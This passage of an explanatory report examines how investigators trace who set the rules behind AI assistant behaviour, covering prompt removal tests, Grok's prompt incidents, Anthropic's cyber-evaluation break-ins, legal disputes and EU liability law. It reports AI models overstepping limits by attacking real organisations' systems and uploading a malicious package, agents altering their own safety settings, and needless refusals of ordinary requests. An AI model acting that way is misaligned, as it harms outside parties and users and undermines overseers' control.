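Removing only the dosing line lowers the refusal rate by three points, and removing only the parent's sentence lowers it by two. Both differences are within sampling error. Removing both nearly eliminates the refusals, so an investigator who tested only the single removals would wrongly conclude that neither rule mattered. This is an experimental version of the "but for" problem, and the investigator can't calculate degrees of responsibility until she has run the test in the last row.

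The 12 refusals in the last row also serve as a baseline. They come from the developer's training or from instructions the pharmacy can't see, and the pharmacy can't remove either.

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, because each extra rule doubles the number. At 200 runs per combination and an assumed price of one cent a run:

| Rules | Combinations | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
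| 2 | 4 | 800 | $8 |
| 5 | 32 | 6,400 | $64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 204,800 | $2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 210 million | About $2.1 million |

A cheaper plan is to remove rules one at a time from the full set, then test each rule alone in an otherwise empty set. For 20 rules, this takes 42 versions and costs $84. It finds any rule that is enough by itself to stop the answer, including both rules in the pharmacy's case. It can miss rules that work only together if another rule would also have stopped the answer. For example, one line might define "restricted topics" and another might forbid discussing them.

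Testing every pair of conflicting instructions is not enough either. Laddha and colleagues show that two models can agree on every pair and still choose differently among three. In conflicts among three or five instructions, even a forecast based on how often a model had followed each source in the same arrangement correctly predicted which instruction it followed in only 44 to 70 per cent of replies.

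To find out which party was responsible, the pharmacy can remove all of one party's rules at once. The platform's, the chain's and the parent's rules make eight combinations, which cost $16 to test. The result will show which party to ask, but not which line to rewrite. The pharmacy may be unable to remove the platform's filter, because some cloud companies don't let customers switch theirs off.

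### Checking a stated prompt or model from outside

A removal test needs the saved prompt and the model version that was running. A regulator or journalist may have to rely on the pharmacy's account of both, and Ansari pointed out that a deployer can lie about which model it is running. Asking the assistant is little help because it may have instructions to keep its prompt private. *Position is Power* concludes that the parties cannot verify which prompts are in use.

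An outsider can still test whether the pharmacy's statement fits the assistant's behaviour. She builds a copy from the stated model and the disclosed prompt, sends the same harmless questions to both, and compares the replies using the same statistics as in the removal test. For example, if the copy refused 30 of 200 dosing questions and the live assistant refused 120, the pharmacy's statement would be incomplete or wrong.

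That result wouldn't tell her what is wrong. The pharmacy may have changed its prompt, switched models or turned on a filter, or the developer may have added a system message that the pharmacy has never seen. A close match doesn't rule out a hidden rule, because a rule about alcohol, for example, wouldn't affect answers to questions about painkillers. She would also need about 800 replies from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, where the refusal rates were 15.5 and 20.8 per cent.

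Building a faithful copy is easiest with an open-weight model. Laddha and colleagues ran their models on their own machines to fix the weights, chat format and randomness settings, because companies that host models add prompts and input handling that users can't see. But they couldn't use the same serving software version or number format for every model, and they warn that such differences may have affected their comparisons. Similar technical differences could also explain a mismatch between a copy and the live assistant.

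If the model is closed, the outsider has to rent it from the developer or a cloud company and trust that the version name is accurate. Dated names, such as the "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" that *Position is Power* lists, help her rerun an old conversation as long as the company still offers that version and hasn't changed the model under the same name. A dishonest deployer might also recognise her account and serve it a different assistant, so she should ask her questions from ordinary customer accounts. Her test shows how the assistant behaves on the day she runs it, which may be months after the refusal.

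### What saved prompts are good for

Prompts are worth saving even though a saved line doesn't prove what caused an output, because nobody can run a removal test without knowing what to remove. A forty-line prompt has about a trillion combinations of lines to keep or remove. If only two of the lines mention medicines, an investigator can start with the four combinations of those two and have an answer the same day for $8. She might miss an effect from a line that doesn't mention medicines, such as "Never sound like a doctor", but she can widen the search if removing both lines changes nothing.

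Saved prompts are also good evidence of what their writers wanted. If the assistant gives a customer a dangerous dose despite a line against dosing advice, the line shows that the app team tried to prevent this and the model didn't comply. If there was no such line, the pharmacy has to explain why. If the assistant refuses a harmless question, the line shows that the refusal matched what the app team wanted, so a complaint about the policy is justified even if the model would have refused anyway.

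Neumann and colleagues recommend keeping versions of prompts and documenting the reason for each change, so that others can evaluate the system again. The experiments on placement suggest that saving the wording alone isn't enough. The pharmacy should save the complete input as the model received it, including the order of the lines, which message each line was in and that message's role. Otherwise an investigator could rebuild the prompt word for word and still get a different refusal rate.

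## Incidents: how investigators found out who had set a rule

The pharmacy is invented, so its saved prompts and logs can be as good as the example needs, but real investigators have usually had less evidence. In the cases below, most of the public evidence comes from a company or government department with a stake in who is found to have set the rule.

### Grok in February and May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains the Grok models and runs them as a chat assistant and as a bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. It was developer, platform operator and deployer at once, so nobody doubted which company was behind Grok's instructions. The open question was who inside the company had written them.

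In February, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. According to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

Users could find the instruction because xAI chose not to hide its prompts. Willison quotes the company as saying it did this because people should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Extracted prompts are normally weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that this instruction was real. Outsiders still have only xAI's word that the employee acted alone.

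The next change was harder to explain as one person's misjudgment. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and it began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts. The edit wasn't a safety rule, but the review was a safeguard that failed to stop it.

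xAI explained all this within about two days. It did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin noted. A company that can time an edit to the nearest few minutes probably has a log entry with an account name on it, so the public doesn't know whether xAI failed to identify the person or decided not to say. "Unauthorised" is also a claim about authority. To test it, an outsider would need to know who had permission to edit the prompt and whether anyone had asked for the change, and xAI published neither.

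Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that week, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause. Anyone with the full prompts from before and after 14 May could have investigated this with a removal test.

xAI promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub with a changelog, stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

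### July 2025: an old instruction comes back

Less than two months later, the X bot was posting antisemitic replies. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot rather than a rogue employee. It said the update had restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said its engineers had found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed the bot's behaviour.

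It is hard to say who set the rule here. Somebody wrote the instructions, somebody retired them, and somebody else made a code change that restored them, perhaps without knowing they existed. A change record that covered only the prompt file might show no edit on the day the bot's behaviour changed, so an investigator would have to look at the software that assembles the prompt.

The newly public prompts didn't help either. One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison couldn't find it in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI's manual process for publishing prompts was inadequate, and suggested that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

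xAI also described two faults in its Grok 4 model that month. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought, it reasoned that it was a product of xAI and searched for what the company or Musk had said on the subject. A user who saw that second behaviour might well suspect a hidden instruction to agree with Musk. According to xAI's statement, which Willison quotes, the model had got there by its own reasoning. The company changed the prompts to stop it and posted the details.

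### How complete the published prompts have been

The repository is still useful for dating changes. xAI says it holds the prompts "for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". By May 2026, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, it also covered features such as search summaries and "Grok Explain".

Neither description mentions Grok's personas, though neither is a full inventory. The personas include a romantic anime character, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed their prompts. One prompt included an instruction to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Somebody at xAI presumably wrote and approved that instruction, and it is the kind that readers of a public prompt library would most want to find.

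xAI has acknowledged and dated every line that appears in the repository, but a line's absence proves very little, because the July instructions were running without appearing there.

### A test environment that was online

In 2026, Anthropic found that it had given its models a false description of the rules they were working under. Anthropic regularly tests how well Claude can hack with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built some of the simulated networks for these exercises. Anthropic therefore developed the model and also used it for its own work, while Irregular supplied the environment it acted in.

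Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were connected to the internet, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it identified the target as real and stopped.

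Anthropic had the evidence on file for months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents above takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped from a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and halts its cyber evaluations |
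| 24 July | Anthropic has identified the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident while gathering transcripts for an outside review |

Once Anthropic looked, it needed about a day. The transcripts recorded the models' actions and written reasoning, which is more than most deployers keep, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples, and only afterwards. Neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

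An investigator who read only the prompt would have concluded that Anthropic had cut off internet access. In the pharmacy, if the system prompt reads "You cannot place orders" but an engineer has left the reordering tool switched on, someone who reads only the prompt will make the same mistake and report a restriction that doesn't exist. The tool's permissions are better evidence of what the assistant can do, and a test order would be better still.

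Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false and the model finds an open connection, it has no instruction to fall back on.

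### Which party left the connection open

In its July account, Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but doesn't explain what each firm thought the other had agreed to do or who configured the network. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the engineering custom of blameless reviews. Such reviews encourage people to admit mistakes and are probably the right approach for preventing the next incident, but they don't identify who set a rule. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing.

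Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour also changed. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

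So the false line in the prompt explains less than it first seemed to, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the later view. The testers had deliberately switched internet access on, yet Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Tracing requires the stated rule to match the configured one, but a match would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

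Outsiders have been able to check a little of Anthropic's account. The company released the Mythos 5 transcript, and *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group used other evidence to work out that the package was called "mlflow-ui". This was possible because the model had left traces in a public registry. The same method wouldn't have worked for the network settings inside Irregular's environment.

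In a letter dated 10 August, 22 members of Congress asked about those settings (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had verified its partner's environment, who had designed the logging, and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. They also asked how often Anthropic's models had modified their own permissions. AI agents have altered safety settings themselves, so a change record must name agents as well as people.

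Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked again whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to review them. He also objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff about confidential matters, so it is much better placed than Congress to establish what happened inside Anthropic. The published terms of the investigation don't mention access to Irregular's records.

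### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic acknowledged writing the rule that it and the US defence department fought over in 2026, so nobody had to search for its author. The dispute was about whether a supplier should be able to impose such a rule on the military.

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic was the developer, its partners ran the platforms, and the department was the deployer. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputed.

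Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the department had broken the policy, only the department would have had any record of it.

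In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". A memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026 required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. At a meeting in February, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

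Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a narrower argument in emails to the department, writing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In a public statement on 26 February he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

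The two sides were partly claiming authority over different things: the department over what soldiers do, and Anthropic over what it sells and on what terms, which a company can normally decide. These claims conflict once the department has built the product into its work. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that a private company would decide which lawful operations its software may support. The department weakened its own case by going much further than buying from another company, which it could have done.

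On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

The government's records weakened its case. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. A reason recorded after a decision is weak evidence of why it was made. The same would be true of a note that the pharmacy's head office added to its change record after a customer complained.

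The memorandum also relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after the department had deployed them, which would have let the company change the rules unseen. The government later backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. That left the claim that the department couldn't trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models. Checking a log of edits can't fully resolve that concern, because a developer's training choices are already built into a model when it arrives.

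A month later, another court reached the opposite result on a different statute. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation that Anthropic had challenged. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The same court had declined in April to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

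The government said it would appeal Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, and Anthropic was considering further steps against the other ruling. Lin's ruling doesn't oblige the military to accept a supplier's limits. She wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, as she had in her March interim order. In practice, a supplier's rule binds the department only if the department signs a contract that contains it.

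Lin's order also describes a small case much closer to the pharmacy's. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Nobody had set a rule against the CDC. The refusals happened because the agency was using the general commercial model, which is configured for the public and has real-time safeguards that can intervene, instead of a version made for government. When Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers later brought up the episode repeatedly, but Lin found nothing in the record indicating that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

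### How these cases came to light

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such cases are. The Grok bot posts its replies where millions of people can read them, so people notice a bad instruction within hours. The same edit to a private assistant might puzzle a few customers and never reach the news. Three incidents in six months may be evidence that xAI had poor controls, but not that its controls were worse than those of companies whose chatbots talk to one person at a time. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

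Anthropic's figures come closest to a rate. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute's figure of nine in 43 is much higher, but the two can't be compared directly because the institute had turned on internet access and counted a wider range of actions.

Neither number measures how often a stated rule and a configured one disagree. When Anthropic checked its internal evaluations, it found other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside, but it didn't say how many. Such mistakes are evidently more common than the incidents they cause. They can also last a long time. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it hadn't noticed for eleven months.

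The incidents aren't independent either. One partner built the environments for all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects that partner to breaches involving three AI companies. Counting those as separate failures would exaggerate how many parties got a setting wrong.

Needless refusals are probably the most under-reported incidents. If a chat assistant won't tell a teenager the dose of a medicine, the teenager will read the packet and nobody will investigate. To estimate how often anyone could find out who set the rule behind such a refusal, researchers would have to try to trace refusals in randomly chosen deployments, including at companies that have never had a complaint.

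## Legal texts and court records: who must keep records and who must answer

In most of these incidents, the company that held the evidence also decided how much of it to publish. Legislators can take that choice away by requiring companies to keep records and disclose them. Courts can order a company to pay or to hand over evidence. But first someone has to work out which company a law applies to, and legal roles only loosely match the four parties in the pharmacy example.

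### The AI Act's roles

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as amended in July, includes both definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes.

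The pharmacy chain is both provider and deployer, because it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, while the teenager and her parent are neither. The company that trained the model has different duties, as the provider of a general-purpose model.

The cloud platform is the hardest party to classify. It may be a distributor, or only a supplier of services to the pharmacy. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the main actors into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which also leaves no separate category for the platform. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

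### Logs for high-risk systems

The Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, and the pharmacy's assistant probably isn't one. A system can be high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, or if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Answering shoppers' questions about medicines isn't on the list. But if the pharmacy added a calculator that worked out doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device, and this example assumes that it does.

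Under Article 12, the calculator must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what a log must contain, including who verified a match. It has no such list for other systems, so an entry that reads "blocked by guardrail", with no version or author, might well be lawful. Technical standards could require more, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing those standards as one reason for the changes.

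Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. Neither article covers logs that only the cloud platform holds, so the pharmacy has to obtain those by contract. Article 25 helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the supplier will give.

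The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. An official who investigated the calculator after two years could still find out how it was supposed to work, but the log of its output for one patient might be gone.

Article 21 lets officials, but not patients, demand a provider's logs. A patient could instead try data-protection law, which entitles her to a copy of the data a company holds about her. That probably includes a log entry about her blocked question, but probably not the guardrail's change record, which contains nothing about her.

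Article 17 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a change record. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to document its procedures for managing modifications and the responsibilities of management and other staff. A signed entry for each version of a guardrail would be a sensible way to comply, but the Act doesn't prescribe one.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Now suppose the pharmacy bought the calculator from a software firm. The firm is then the provider and the chain is only the deployer. Under Article 25, the chain would take over the provider's duties if it did any of three things:

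1. put its own name on the high-risk system;
2. made a substantial modification to it;
3. changed the purpose of an ordinary system so that it became high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. If the firm's assessment allowed customers to adjust a warning threshold, head office could adjust it freely. But if an engineer on the app team deleted the firm's check on maximum doses, the chain might immediately become the provider, even if no one at head office knew.

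The firm would then stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to provide the chain with documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this duty or the one on written agreements. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

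Legal responsibility can therefore depend on who changed which setting and whether the firm had planned for the change. A court or regulator would need the pharmacy's change record and the firm's assessment to decide who the provider was.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of these rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the dates for high-risk systems:

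| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Giving information about a model to firms that build on it (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 for new models; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and role rules (Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26) for uses on the high-risk list | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
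| The same rules for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The rules mostly do not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates until their designs undergo "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change. A private company that wants to rely on the exemption in 2029 will need to show what its system looked like before the relevant new date and what it has changed since, so it has good reason to start keeping dated versions now.

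### What the model's developer owes the pharmacy

Article 53 already applies to the developer, for ordinary products as well as high-risk ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most advanced models.

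artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum content. The developer must supply its acceptable-use policy, for example, so the pharmacy will know the contract's rules. The annex doesn't mention system messages or filters that the developer adds, or later changes to them. The pharmacy could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without knowing about a hidden instruction on medicines. The developer could reply that the instruction is a trade secret, which Article 53 protects. Reed and colleagues give commercial confidentiality as the likeliest reason that knowledge of risks stays with one supplier and never reaches the firm using the AI.

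A firm that thinks a developer is withholding too much information can complain to the European Commission through a channel it opened in July (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The pharmacy qualifies because it built its own system on the model, but its customers do not.

### System prompts in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number" of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

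One model can run with many prompts, and the Code doesn't specify which ones a developer must submit. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a developer must submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. These prompts can differ. Grok 4's chat prompt contained an instruction on political questions that was missing from the prompt for firms renting the model. Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't cover prompts that other firms write, since the developer can't foresee them. On this reading, the AI Office would receive the developer's prompts but not the pharmacy's line about dosing.

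Chan also suggests comparing the submitted prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted. Large inconsistencies might mean that a company submitted a prompt it doesn't use. They wouldn't prove this, but they could justify asking the company about them.

The Code doesn't require companies to keep a version history of their prompts. Neumann and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require change logs, or a new evaluation when a company edits a prompt. Companies revise prompts so often that the AI Office could easily hold text that is several versions old. The chapter also doesn't require companies to show the prompts to the public, or to the pharmacy and others who build on the model.

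### The US government as a customer

The American government has used its position as a buyer. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to check this in December, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The subject is political bias, but the memo sorts the rules on a model largely by who set them:

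| What an agency may ask about | Examples | Who sets it, in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Training and built-in instructions | System prompts, and types of output that filters restrict | Developer |
| Enterprise-level controls | Custom instructions added to the model's own prompts or filters | Deployer (the agency) |
| Third-party modifications | Prompts, classifiers, fine-tuning and filters added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | Platform operator or reseller |

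An agency may also ask about any change made to comply with another government's regulations. This question is unusually useful for tracing because it covers the reason for a rule as well as its content. If a developer made its model more cautious about medicines to satisfy a European regulator, the answer should reveal that, even though a copy of the prompt might not.

All of this is optional. At a minimum, an agency must request the acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, help for users and a way to send feedback. This minimum doesn't include prompts, but an agency can ask for more if its planned use justifies it. In a footnote, OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but the memo has no general requirement to date or number prompts.

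OMB admits that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and that sources closer to the developer generally have more information. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo exempts national security systems and will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

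Agencies should make the transparency requirements a condition of payment, and they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A pharmacy chain could put the same three headings into its contract with a cloud platform, but a small chain would have far less bargaining power than the government.

### Prompt text as a stand-in for behaviour

The second half of *Prompt Governance?* examines what governments expect from system prompts. Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that deal explicitly with prompts and found only eight: the EU's Code, the two American documents, three from the UK, one from Singapore and one from Australia.

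Some less prominent documents are closer to what an investigator needs. In a trial of language models for assessing procurement applications, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to use change controls for its prompts so it can document how each panel's applications were evaluated. Singapore's draft guide proposes testing whether a system prompt causes "over-filtering", which would include the needless refusal in the pharmacy example.

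Neumann and colleagues mainly criticise the American and European documents for treating the wording of a prompt as a stand-in for the model's behaviour. OMB mentions prompts under training, enterprise controls and third-party modifications, but leaves them out of its list of evaluations. An agency could therefore accept a well-written prompt as evidence of neutrality without checking whether the model follows it. The EU's Code is better because it gives the prompt to the model's evaluators, but it doesn't require them to assess whether the prompt has a stable effect.

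The criticism seems right, although it is slightly unfair to OMB, since an agency can request the results of bias tests along with the prompts. Neither document requires a comparison of the model's answers with and without the disclosed prompt. Experiments on placement and order suggest that the results could easily surprise both the vendor and the regulator.

The researchers also warn that a company may apply one country's restriction everywhere because maintaining several versions costs more. A customer in Dublin could then get a refusal that stems from a requirement for American agencies, and nothing in the pharmacy's records would show this.

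### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

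These laws don't cover the pharmacy's settings, because the chain hasn't trained a frontier model and the laws address much larger risks. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

One clause in the California law would still be a good model for deployers. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This creates a public record of what changed and why, though it covers a company-wide policy and doesn't have to identify the employee who approved the change.

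### The new product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, strengthens injured people's claims against software companies by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for death, injury, damage to private property and certain losses of data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

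If the dose calculator tells a patient to take too much and she needs hospital treatment, three parts of the directive affect who must answer for the harm.

The first is control after sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the product went into circulation. Manufacturers can no longer use that defence if the defect was caused by an update within their control, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the developer updates the model and the calculator starts ignoring kidney disease, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the model was safe in March.

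A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If the chain removed a software firm's check on maximum doses and offered the altered calculator to patients, it would be liable like any other manufacturer. Liability would again depend on who made the change, and also on whether the software firm had authorised it.

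The directive's rules on evidence may help investigators most. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A patient who knows only what appeared on her screen could use these rules to obtain the guardrail's versions, the decision log and the record of approvals.

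A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, which could reward poor record-keeping. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the court to presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company would then want a good log for its own defence.

The claimant also doesn't need to prove whose rule failed, because companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable and she can recover full compensation from any one of them.

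Defendants may argue that a wrong dose is only information, not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but said to leave it on for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such. The patient would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the number. That seems the better argument when the software is a dose calculator, but it is weaker when a general assistant misquotes a leaflet. Courts haven't settled when a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software.

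### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian tribunal has considered who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the assistant on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The same reply linked to a web page explaining that the airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

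Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

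Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, which the airline's own page contradicted. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so nobody established whether a prompt, a model or an old document had caused the mistake. The tribunal could decide who had to answer to the customer without finding out who had set the faulty rule.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the claim was for money lost by relying on a false statement. Someone who got a wrong answer about a dose from the pharmacy's assistant could make a similar argument. The teenager whose question it refused to answer would struggle to do so, because the reply was true and she could read the packet.

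### *Raine v. OpenAI*

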